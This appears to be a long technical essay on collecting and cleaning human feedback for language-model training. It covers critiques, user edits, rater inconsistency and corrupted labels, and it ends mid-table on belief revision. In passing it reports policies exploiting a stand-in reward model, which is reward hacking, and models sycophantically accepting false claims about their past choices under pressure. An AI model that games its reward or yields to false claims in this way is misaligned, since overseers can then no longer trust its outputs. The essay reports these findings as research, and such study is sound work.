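The result did not repeat when other people wrote the feedback. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired experienced raters to critique the single most important shortcoming in each of 5,000 summaries. A model fine-tuned using 100 of these critiques did worse than the model that wrote the original summaries. The researchers suspect that their own earlier feedback was more useful because it often stated what the new summary should include. This suggests asking raters to write "It was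 1969" instead of "The date is wrong".

The old method of choosing the rewrite closest in meaning to the feedback also failed. Feedback from many people was more varied, and the method worked no better on it than picking at random. The researchers instead asked the language model whether each rewrite incorporated the feedback and kept the one for which it answered "yes" most confidently. Evaluators preferred these choices to random ones 56% of the time.

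With all 5,000 critiques, the method beat the other kinds of fine-tuning:

| Model | Preferred to summaries by hired writers |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the original summaries | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained to imitate the original summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained to imitate the hired writers | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained to imitate rewrites based on critiques | 31.3% |

These percentages are lower than in 2022 partly because the hired writers were better than the Reddit users. Imitating the rewrites worked only slightly better than imitating the hired writers, but any lead is surprising because evaluators thought the hired writers' summaries were better. The rewrites were much easier for GPT-3 to predict, so it could probably imitate them more closely. A rater's polished rewrite may similarly be too unlike the policy's own writing for the policy to learn much from it.

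Comparisons were still valuable. The researchers trained a reward model on the same raters' choices and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model that had written the originals. This beat every fine-tuned model, although generating 64 summaries for each request takes a lot of computation. Choosing among 64 summaries from the critique-trained model in the same way worked best, with a win rate of 50.8%.

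### Critiques that train the grader

Critiques can also improve reward models, some of which write an assessment of two answers before choosing the better one. Developers commonly train these models by rewarding the correct choice, but with only two options, a bad assessment will often still lead to it. For example, if raters chose answer B, a model that chooses B because the other answer gives the wrong year gets the same reward as a model that chooses B because it is longer.

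Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to tell such cases apart. Their data consists of 12,000 pairs with critiques, from the HelpSteer3 project, and 48,000 pairs with only a label. An existing language model turns the human critiques into lists of key points that a good assessment should cover. A second model learns to write such lists for new pairs, including those without critiques. A third checks the reward model's assessment against the list and marks each point as covered, missing or wrong. The assessment then receives a score:

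q = 2 × covered / (2 × covered + missing + 2 × wrong)

Suppose the list for draft 0 contains three points: the year is wrong, the second sentence is rude, and the vocabulary suits a child. An assessment that mentions the rudeness, omits the wrong year and describes the vocabulary as too difficult scores 2/(2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. An assessment that gets all three points right scores 1. The reward model receives a reward of 0 if its verdict is wrong and 1 plus a multiple of q if it is right.

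When all the reward model's sampled assessments of a pair of answers reach the wrong verdict, they receive the same reward and so provide no training signal. Li and colleagues then give the model the key points that one assessment missed and have it assess the pair again, without revealing which answer raters preferred. If the new verdict is right, the new assessment replaces the old one.

They tested the method on seven benchmarks for reward models. A reward model based on Qwen3-4B averaged 62.9 before training, 65.9 after training on verdicts alone, and 69.2 with the full method. For Gemma3-12B, the averages were 63.1, 67.4 and 70.3. With Gemma3-12B, 17.1% of the correct verdicts rested on an unreliable assessment, and this share rose to 25.8% when they removed the reward for covering key points. Quality also improved as they increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while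 keeping the same 60,000 pairs.

The improvement carried over to policies when the researchers used the Gemma reward models to train copies of a small Qwen model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the full method raised the policy's score from 84.8 to 87.1, while the reward model trained on verdicts alone lowered it to 83.7. On Arena-Hard, the full method raised the score from 15.2 to 21.4, and verdicts alone raised it to 19.2.

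In these experiments, an assessment counted as unreliable if GPT-5.5 judged that it shared too little of the human critic's main argument. A reward model that identified a real error the critic had missed could therefore look unreliable. The training reward also gives no credit for a correct point that isn't on the list.

### Fresh feedback as the policy changes

A reward model's scores become less reliable as training moves the policy away from the answers the reward model learned from. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to correct this by training the policy against a stand-in for an expert, collecting the expert's written feedback on the policy's latest answers, updating the stand-in and resuming training.

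They ran two experiments. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In each, the stand-in was another copy of the policy's starting model. The researchers first trained the policy on the expert's own scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings, and used the resulting improvement as the maximum. They then measured how much of it each cheaper method achieved:

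| Method | Qwen3-8B | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback turned into a rubric in the stand-in's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Stand-in fine-tuned on written feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| The same, with more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

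Putting expert feedback in the prompt helped Qwen but not Haiku, which was already a fairly good judge and did about as well without it. Nearly all of Qwen's gain came early, because rewriting the rubric did little once the policy had learned to exploit the stand-in. Replacing the rubric with sample gradings for each task also achieved about 35% for Qwen and nothing for Haiku. Fine-tuning worked much better for both models.

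The written comments in the feedback made a large difference. When Ye and Benton trained Qwen's stand-in to predict only the expert's scores, the policy learned to exploit it within 200 training steps of every update, even though the stand-in had as much data as the best written-feedback version. In another test, written feedback worked as well without scores as with them. These results are some of the most direct evidence available on whether developers should pay for comments as well as ratings.

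A language model, Claude Opus, wrote all the feedback. It reasons at length before giving a score, so its comments probably match its scores closely. A tired person may write less, leave out the decisive reason or invent a justification for a choice already made. The study also covered only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

### Edits that only need to help a little

People who use a writing assistant often edit its drafts for their own purposes. A customer-service worker may correct a refund date and send the email without polishing the rest. The edited email is probably better than the draft, though it isn't ideal.

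*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) showed that a system can learn from corrections that improve its answers without making them optimal. In each round, the system offers its best guess and the user returns something better. Suppose the user's version closes at least a fraction α of the gap in value between the guess and the best possible answer. If α is 0.1 and the best answer is worth 100 points, the user would improve a guess worth 50 points to at least 55. The system doesn't receive these point values, only which version the user prefers.

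They proved that the system's average shortfall from the best possible answers then obeys this limit:

average shortfall ≤ (average error in the edits)/α + constant/(α√T)

T is the number of rounds. If every edit is good enough, the first term is zero and the limit shrinks towards zero as edits accumulate, although halving it takes four times as many edits. An editor who closes a tenth of the gap each time needs 100 times as many edits as a perfect editor to reach the same limit. If users keep making harmful edits, the first term doesn't shrink, however long training lasts.

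To check whether real behaviour fits the model, the researchers studied 16 students searching the web. They moved each student's clicked results to the top of the list, as if the student had edited it. The new order was better for about 60% of searches and worse for about 10%.

The proof assumes that an answer's value is a weighted sum of features the system can observe. A system that tracks only length and vocabulary could never learn why 1969 is better than 1959. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) addresses this by asking users for critiques as well as edits, so the system can add features it lacks.

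Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) extended the method to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They pair each draft with its edited version and train on the pairs with DPO. Under their more general guarantee, the shortfall stays small if the model learns to rank such pairs well, but the guarantee doesn't cover how quickly a large language model will learn to do so.

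In the experiments, a stronger model played the user. The policy improved even when this simulated user replaced only the last five tokens of a summary. With GPT-4 as the judge, a summariser trained on slightly better answers from the simulated user beat its starting model 67% of the time, compared with 56% for one trained on ordinary choices between two of the policy's own answers. For a general assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%. One likely reason for the gap is that edits bring in wording the policy might not have produced itself.

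The policy kept improving even when more than 35% of the summary edits and 45% of the assistant edits made the answer worse. The simulated mistakes were mild, though, because the user model returned the best of its failed attempts when it couldn't find an improvement. Real users may confidently hold the same false belief, and their edits would then push the policy in the same wrong direction.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare different ways of using the same edit. The edited text can be an example to imitate, or it can form a preference pair with the draft. The amount of editing can also serve as a penalty, since a draft that needs more changes is presumably worse. Their theory predicts that imitation works well if users correct the draft fully and badly if they stop halfway, and that preference pairs are less sensitive to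 incomplete edits.

They tested the first two uses with simulated editors. A thorough editor applied all of its hidden preferences, such as "bullet points" and "brief", and a partial editor applied only some of them each time. The table shows how much the thorough editor later had to change the trained policy's drafts, relative to their length, so lower is better:

| Trained on | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
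|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitation worked only with the thorough editor, as the theory predicts. DPO was less sensitive to the editor's thoroughness on emails, but with the thorough editor it made summaries worse than they were without training. Policies trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the outputs. Adding the imitation loss helped greatly with summaries but did not help with emails. A developer with a log of edits should therefore test several losses on new users before choosing one.

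### Costs and failures

Marking passages can add little time when raters already have to read carefully. In CH-Wang and colleagues' project, comparing two long answers took 419 seconds, or 455 when raters also marked passages in both. A thousand rater hours would cover about 7,900 marked comparisons or 8,600 plain ones. Each marked comparison could also yield about ten preference pairs instead of one, although pairs from the same answer overlap and so are worth less than ten separate judgements. Marking would probably add a larger share to the time for short answers.

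Critiques and rewrites require more writing. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their dataset and human evaluations, or about $8 for each training post. For each post, a rater compared two summaries, critiqued a third and wrote an ideal one. A developer can save money by collecting critiques on only some pairs, as Li and colleagues did.

A wrong critique can do more damage than a wrong choice. If a rater says the moon landing was in 1968, a model that follows the critique will write 1968, and a selection step that picks the rewrite closest to the feedback will favour the error. For factual corrections, the rater should supply a source, and someone who knows the subject should check the correction before the model rewrites the response. A correct critique can also cause problems if the policy applies it too widely, for example by never mentioning cheese in any answer to a child.

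A rewrite may fail even when the critique is right. In Scheurer and colleagues' study, only 57.4% of the selected rewrites fixed the most important point in the feedback. Evaluators preferred the selected rewrites to the original summaries 69.1% of the time, compared with 59.4% for rewrites the model produced without feedback. A developer who labels every rewrite as the winner could therefore reverse the preference in up to three in ten pairs.

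Rewrites can also add new faults. CH-Wang and colleagues give an example in which Llama revised a comment about a restaurant review. The reviewer had complained that the nachos had too few toppings. The revised comment was longer and described this complaint as reflecting "a broader expectation for attention to detail in nacho preparation", which adds nothing useful. A second rater should compare at least a sample of rewrites with the originals, without knowing which is which. If the rater prefers the original, the developer should discard the pair or reverse its label.

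Raters may also correct the style but miss errors of substance. Anyone can see that "stupid child" is rude, but a rater has to know or look up the year of the landing. If she fixes only the insult, the new pair teaches the policy to be polite but nothing about the year. Training the policy to imitate her rewrite would also teach it the wrong year. If most critics work this way, a reward model trained on their critiques may learn to score tone and ignore factual errors.

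Comparing how often raters tick "factually wrong" and "too wordy" gives a first indication of whether they overlook factual errors, but few factual complaints could also mean that the answers are accurate. Planting known errors in some of the answers is a better test. If raters fix the tone of these answers but leave the errors, the developer needs different raters for the facts, or a separate fact-checking step before anyone comments on style.

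## Telling a correction from an unstable answer

When a rater reverses an earlier preference, the two votes alone don't show whether she corrected a mistake. For example, a rater compares two explanations of the moon landing and picks A, then sees the same pair three days later and picks B. She may have realised that A gives the wrong year, which would make her second answer a correction. She may instead have misread something or clicked the wrong button on one of the two days, or she may have no settled view and pick more or less at random. A developer who always keeps the newer vote will fix some errors but will often replace one arbitrary choice with another.

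### How often raters contradict themselves

Test-retest agreement is how often a rater gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. It can't be measured in most preference datasets, because no rater sees the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

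| Original judgement | Same answer preferred again | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some of the other 32% may not have been reversals, since a switch to "about the same" also counted as a change. Strong preferences changed less often than weak ones, as one would expect, but there were so few comparisons that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers still relied on it when they left the "slightly better" judgements out of their reward-model experiments.

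A simple model shows what 68% could mean. Suppose that a rater has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it with probability p each time, independently:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 68% gives p = 0.8, so the rater goes against her usual preference one time in five. When her two answers conflict, each is equally likely to be the exception, so under this model replacing the old answer with the new one gains nothing on average. Agreement would also be 68% if she had firm views on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, and one retest isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

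Some judgements may be more stable than preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were, then scored some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Individual raters' scores were highly stable, although different raters agreed only modestly about overall similarity.

### Four explanations for an inconsistent rating

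Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on research into opinion surveys, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question at different times. They sort raters' responses into four types, and applied the scheme to 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model:

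| Type | What happened | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no view but had to answer | Exclude or give less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen raters | 4 |
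| Genuine preference | The rater had a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Use for training | 1 |

One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. Another rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A third gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the question, which suggests careless reading. The one genuine but unsettled preference came from a rater who gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot's reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection.

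These 44 cases can't show how common each type is. The researchers selected only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, which excluded steady judgements. They also classified the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Several published examples include a score of exactly 50, which might come from a rater who left the slider in the middle.

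The scheme also doesn't account for a rater who has learned something. If the rater gave the repeated question a 47 first and a 1 later, the 1 was a correction, and the developer should keep it.

### How common is inconsistency?

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for pairs of similar items that the same person scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 similar pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 among 673 (36%) in the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100.

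Both counts include scoring differences that may be sensible. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases involved identical answers, and a rater may have good reason to score two different answers differently. An appendix gives a much higher figure for PRISM, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%). That total is so large that it may include different models' answers to the same prompt, which PRISM's participants were supposed to tell apart.

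The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests. In four of them, the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences were on these four pairs and in the direction the researchers expected.

The other three pairs made the same request in different words, so they are a cleaner test. A rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The researchers may have been too strict even here, because raters as a group scored the first version 15 points higher, and many of them may have seen a real difference between the two.

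The 15-point threshold also affects the totals. It is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores for similar items. In a broader set of similar pairs, a limit of two standard deviations, calculated separately for each rater, reduced the share counted as inconsistent from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms. For preference pairs, a score change matters only if it changes which answer wins. A rater who moves an answer from 80 to 60 still prefers it to one she scores at 40.

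### Removing inconsistent raters

Filtering out inconsistent raters appears to flip the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for about 11% of the PluriHarms prompts, rather than the 18.6% that Ghafouri and colleagues report. They divided the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew groups of five, and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with groups drawn from all raters, groups from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and groups from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two.

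Small changes in the group can easily flip verdicts in this dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled it with borderline requests. The consistent half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive.

Their measure of inconsistency makes this hard to interpret. PluriHarms showed nobody the same request twice, so the researchers measured how much each person's scores varied among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's scores. A careful rater who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to one about causing it will look less consistent on this measure than someone who gives both 90. Using the measure to filter raters could therefore remove some of the most discerning ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody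 yet knows whether this kind of filtering or weighting improves reward models.

Some researchers would reply that ordinary noise models are enough. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for chance, and a developer can add terms for erratic or lenient raters and for items that are hard to judge. On this view, someone who picks A three times out of four weakly prefers A, and a developer can train on that weak preference.

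Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these extensions exist and that this reading often suits preferences formed on the spot, but they argue that the four types need different treatment. A noise model may give all unstable labels less weight, but a developer should rewrite a confusing question and discard ratings of greetings. They add that standard noise models handle errors poorly when they are all biased in the same direction.

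The argument about treatment is the more convincing of the two, since the evidence for a permissive lean depends on a doubtful measure, and a noise model could include a term for lenient raters anyway. The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to, because a noise model needs the repeated judgements that Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to collect. With only one label per pair, it can't distinguish a rater's wavering from her unusual taste.

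### Raters who defend choices they didn't make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a strong reason not to check a rater's past choice by showing it to her and asking her to explain it. Earlier psychologists had asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly switched the photographs, and found that most people defended the face they had rejected. Wu repeated the experiment with chatbot answers.

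Fifty people each judged 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early preference data. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the person to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

In 182 of these 200 swaps, or 91%, the participant's justification did not object. Language models classified the justifications, and Wu reports checking the classifications manually:

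| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Was too vague to fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the participants made their choices before the swap and may have made them sincerely. Some people probably noticed a swap and said nothing, since nine participants described the swaps in a final questionnaire without having objected to any. The page also hid the second answer, whereas Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both in view, which might make a swap easier to spot.

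The experiment shows that a rater's agreement with a past choice presented as hers is weak evidence that she made it or still believes in it. If a wrong click had stored the wrong answer, most of these participants would have left it uncorrected. Some would have given a reason for it, which a developer who trains on critiques might also have used. A review page should therefore show both answers, hide the earlier choice, and ask for a fresh judgement and a reason. The reason is more useful if it mentions something true of only one answer, unlike "Good response. I like it", which would fit either.

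Language models are not a safe substitute for the human reviewer. Wu had 15 models, all older than today's leading ones, choose an answer and explain why, then calmly and falsely told them that they had preferred the other. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some seemed to rely on rereading their own explanations. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give its choice without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the user applied social pressure, saying that the other answer was much better and suggesting that the model reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91% across the 13 models that Wu tested properly. A model that reviews a conflict should therefore also judge the pair afresh, without access to anyone else's preference.

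### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured the damage that wrong labels cause by reversing a random share of the labels in Anthropic's data and training reward models on the result. The reward margin is the average gap between a reward model's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer. It fell by half when 16.3% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were reversed for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. Accuracy, meaning how often the reward model put the preferred answer first, hardly moved until the corruption was severe. For DeBERTa:

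| Labels reversed | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Pairs ordered differently from the uncorrupted model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this. Suppose that 95% of raters prefer A to B, which corresponds to a gap of three points between their scores. If random errors reverse 16.3% of the labels, about 80% still favour A, and the best-fitting gap falls to 1.4. A still ranks first, so measured accuracy does not change, but the smaller gap means that fine-tuning pushes the policy less strongly towards A. If every gap shrank in the same proportion, the developer could compensate by lowering the penalty β.

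The last column shows that, besides the shrinkage, the corrupted models ordered some pairs differently. They also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

The pairs that raters are most likely to get wrong may matter most. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, but this time chose either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Reversing the largest-margin pairs left most of the reward signal intact, while reversing the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa ordered 23% of pairs differently after the large-margin reversals and 40% after the small-margin ones.

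This result is surprising, because a clear preference gives the model more information than a near tie. Wu's explanation is that the model learns mostly from close calls. This fits the fact that a correctly labelled clear case soon stops changing the scores, but under the formula a reversed clear case changes them more than a reversed close call does. The finding needs to be replicated on other data. If it holds, false corrections are especially harmful, because unstable raters reverse themselves most often on close calls.

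Wu used a best-of-N test to see how the corrupted reward models would affect the answers people receive. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest among the first N. The uncorrupted reward model then scored the selected answers. Choosing from more answers helped less as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption the selected answers were no better than ones chosen at random. Yet every corrupted model gave its own selections higher scores as N grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

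A reward model trained on labels that carry no information should be expected to give random answers, so the results at lower corruption are more relevant. No human judged the picks, and no policy was trained on the scores. Wu also points out that perhaps 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong, and that the larger reward models companies use may tolerate more errors.

### Changes that come from practice

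Some changes of mind are improvements. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify social influence techniques, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

On average, raters kept only 65% of their labels for each technique. Some of the changes followed a pattern, with raters often replacing the broad label "liking" with a more specific one. They also became more confident. The later labels made slightly better training data. A language model given 30 examples scored 0.521 at matching other labels in the dataset when the examples had the early labels, and 0.536 when they had the later ones.

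The test labels came from the same raters' work in the middle two weeks. The later labels may have matched them better partly because the raters had settled into shared habits, whether or not those habits were right, and not only because the raters had learned.

It is easier to see what raters have learned when they give reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, with the names removed.

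The raters upheld 88.6% of their own explanations on review, and a majority of their colleagues upheld 82.8%. In one example, a text said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprinted advertisement. A rater judged that this contradicted the statement that such advertisements can cost as much as $5. When reviewing this explanation, the rater also saw a colleague's point that the text gave only the lowest price, and rejected the original explanation. Two of the other three raters still accepted it, so a majority vote would have preserved the mistake.

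This procedure separates errors from reasonable disagreement better than a retest alone, because the rater judges a specific argument. But it could also lead raters to defer to a well-written explanation. The task was about logic, where an argument can be plainly wrong. Explanations may resolve fewer disagreements when raters are choosing the better of two poems.

### Changes that come from strain

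Tiredness or distress could also change what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend a long time on disturbing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but presents no evidence from raters. Most of the evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderation, and they say little is known about people who compare answers.

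Their mathematics shows why such an effect would matter if it exists. Suppose that raters make 20% of judgements under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Overall preference for that answer rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. As with biased recruitment, hiring more people under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift. A rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the score gap between the two answers, but with a penalty β of 0.1 it multiplies the best policy's odds of giving the comforting answer rather than the other by about 3.3.

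A retest could easily miss the effect of fatigue, because a rater who is exhausted on both Monday and Thursday may give the same answer twice and appear reliable. To detect it, developers would need to compare her judgements at different times of day and after different kinds of work.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot that outsiders could run on three published versions of one open model, from successive stages of its training. It would measure how quickly and strongly each version offers emotional support to people in distress. They acknowledge that any difference could come from the training data or methods, so the pilot would test their measurements but could not show that strained raters caused the difference.

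### A procedure for classifying conflicts

A developer can tell corrections from unstable answers more reliably by planning repeat judgements before collection begins. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, in a different session where possible, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents a judgement, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

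They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats and true agreement of 68%, the margin of error is about ±20 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a typical rater from one who picks randomly between two answers, because a random rater would still agree with herself about half the time. A low score is therefore a reason to give that rater more repeats before deciding whether to drop her labels.

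Raters should not know which items are repeats. Some repeats should be exact copies, to show how much a rater's choices vary when nothing has changed. Others should reverse the order of the two responses. A rater who always picks the left response will agree with herself on every exact repeat and on none of the reversed ones. A third group should change only the wording of the question, for example from "Is this response helpful?" to "Does this response assist the user effectively?" If order and wording change together, the developer can't tell which one affected the rater's choice.

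The rater should choose and give a reason with both answers in view, on the first occasion as well as the second. Only after the second judgement should the software show her the earlier choice and reason, and ask which of the two reasons still holds. The pattern of answers then suggests what to do:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Choices follow position on the screen | The rater is not reading carefully | Check her other labels |
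| Choices change with the wording | The question is ambiguous | Rewrite the instructions |
| The first reason describes the answer she rejected | She clicked the wrong button | Ask a second rater to check |
| The new reason names a fault that someone can verify | She is correcting an error | Ask a second rater to check |
| Both reasons are vague | She has no settled view | Treat the pair as close to a tie |
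| Both reasons are specific and she stands by both | She weighs two qualities differently each time | Ask for separate scores |

The second rater should judge the pair without seeing either earlier choice, and only then assess the stated fault.

A second rater is less useful for questions of taste, because a disagreement about tone doesn't show that the first rater misreported her own preference. The developer can instead ask the first rater a third time. Her first two answers conflict, so the third decides the majority. If she picks her usual favourite 80% of the time, the majority answer will match that favourite 80% of the time, compared with 50% for keeping either of the first two answers.

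### How many false corrections to expect

Suppose a developer has raters repeat 500 comparisons. In 15 of them (3%), the rater corrects a real error in the first label. In the other 485, nothing has changed, and raters repeat their first answer 68% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Chance alone would produce about 155 conflicts (485 × 0.32), so a developer who accepted every new answer would make about 155 false corrections along with the 15 real ones.

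The checks reduce this number. Assume that raters name a verifiable fault in 90% of real corrections and 10% of false ones, and that a second rater agrees with 90% of the real corrections that remain and half of the false ones:

| Corrections accepted | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conflict | 15 | 155 | 9% |
| Only those with a verifiable fault | 13.5 | 15.5 | 47% |
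| Only those that a second rater also supports | 12 | 8 | 61% |

The two checks remove about 95% of the false corrections, but they also remove about three of the 15 real ones. Roughly two in five of the accepted changes are still wrong. If a fault could affect many other labels, the developer might want a third opinion before recording the change.

The percentages for the two checks are guesses, which a developer should replace with figures from a pilot. The result also depends heavily on how common real errors are. If 10% of the first labels were wrong instead of 3%, the same checks would accept about 40 real corrections and 7 false ones, so 85% of the changes would be right. Experts could estimate the actual error rate by reviewing a small random sample of the original labels.

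## Recording a judgement that overturns an earlier one

After a developer accepts a correction as genuine, the earlier judgement is still in the dataset. Deleting it is often wrong, because the rater may have meant only to narrow it, or the developer may have changed the instructions since the rater gave it, in which case the rater made no mistake. The developer needs to record how the two judgements relate, as well as which is newer.

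### Resolving a contradiction or working around it

AI safety researchers faced this question while planning how a person could supervise a system through reinforcement learning. One proposal assumes that no one can judge every possible comparison consistently. Scoring actions separately makes the inconsistency worse. Someone who estimates how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks a cup of coffee, and then how happy she will be if she doesn't, will get two large, uncertain numbers whose difference is mostly noise.

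The proposal therefore has the judge compare actions directly. Two agents each suggest an action, and each receives a reward equal to how much the judge prefers its suggestion to the other's, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Once neither can gain by changing its strategy, neither should suggest anything clearly worse than an alternative it could have found.

*Twenty-three AI alignment research project definitions*, a list of ideas drawn from a series of posts on this kind of supervision, includes a project to find out whether judges who contradict themselves would stop the two agents from settling on good behaviour quickly enough.

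When the author put the idea to an online forum in 2019, a commenter thought that if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the developer should flag the contradiction and ask the person to resolve it, not look for a way around it. The author replied that the contradiction may appear only after training has begun. The agents may suggest something new, and the judge's reaction may show that her earlier rewards were wrong, when those rewards have already changed the agents. A developer could save every action, reward and intermediate version of the agents, then rewind and retrain with revised rewards, but this is difficult with large models.

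The commenter was talking about the judgements and the author was talking about the trained system, so both can be right. The commenter's advice is fairly easy to follow with preference pairs, because the pairs stay on file and the developer can go back to the rater.

### Adding, withdrawing and revising

In ordinary deductive logic, extra premises never remove a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* gives the formal version of this property, called monotony. Write Cn(Γ) for everything that follows from a set of premises Γ:

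if φ is in Cn(Γ), then φ is in Cn(Γ ∪ Γ′)

Inference is monotonic if whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. In non-monotonic inference, new information can lead a person to withdraw a conclusion even though, as *Non-monotonic inference* (2005) points out, all the original premises remain.

Suppose a rater picks answer A over answer B on Monday, and the developer concludes that A is better. On Thursday the rater notices that A gives the wrong year for the moon landing and picks B. The developer's conclusion has to change, but it is still true that the rater picked A on Monday. If the dataset stores only "A is better", correcting that entry also erases the record of Monday's choice.

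In the 1980s, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson developed a theory of how a person's beliefs should change, now known as AGM after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, by Hansson (2026), defines its three operations on a set of beliefs K, which includes everything that follows from those beliefs:

| Operation | What happens | Example with feedback |
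|---|---|---|
| Expansion, K + p | p joins the set and nothing leaves | A rater who prefers A to B adds that A has a lively opening |
| Contraction, K ÷ p | p leaves the set and nothing joins | The developer learns that the rater clicked at random, and withdraws "A is better than B" without concluding that B is better |
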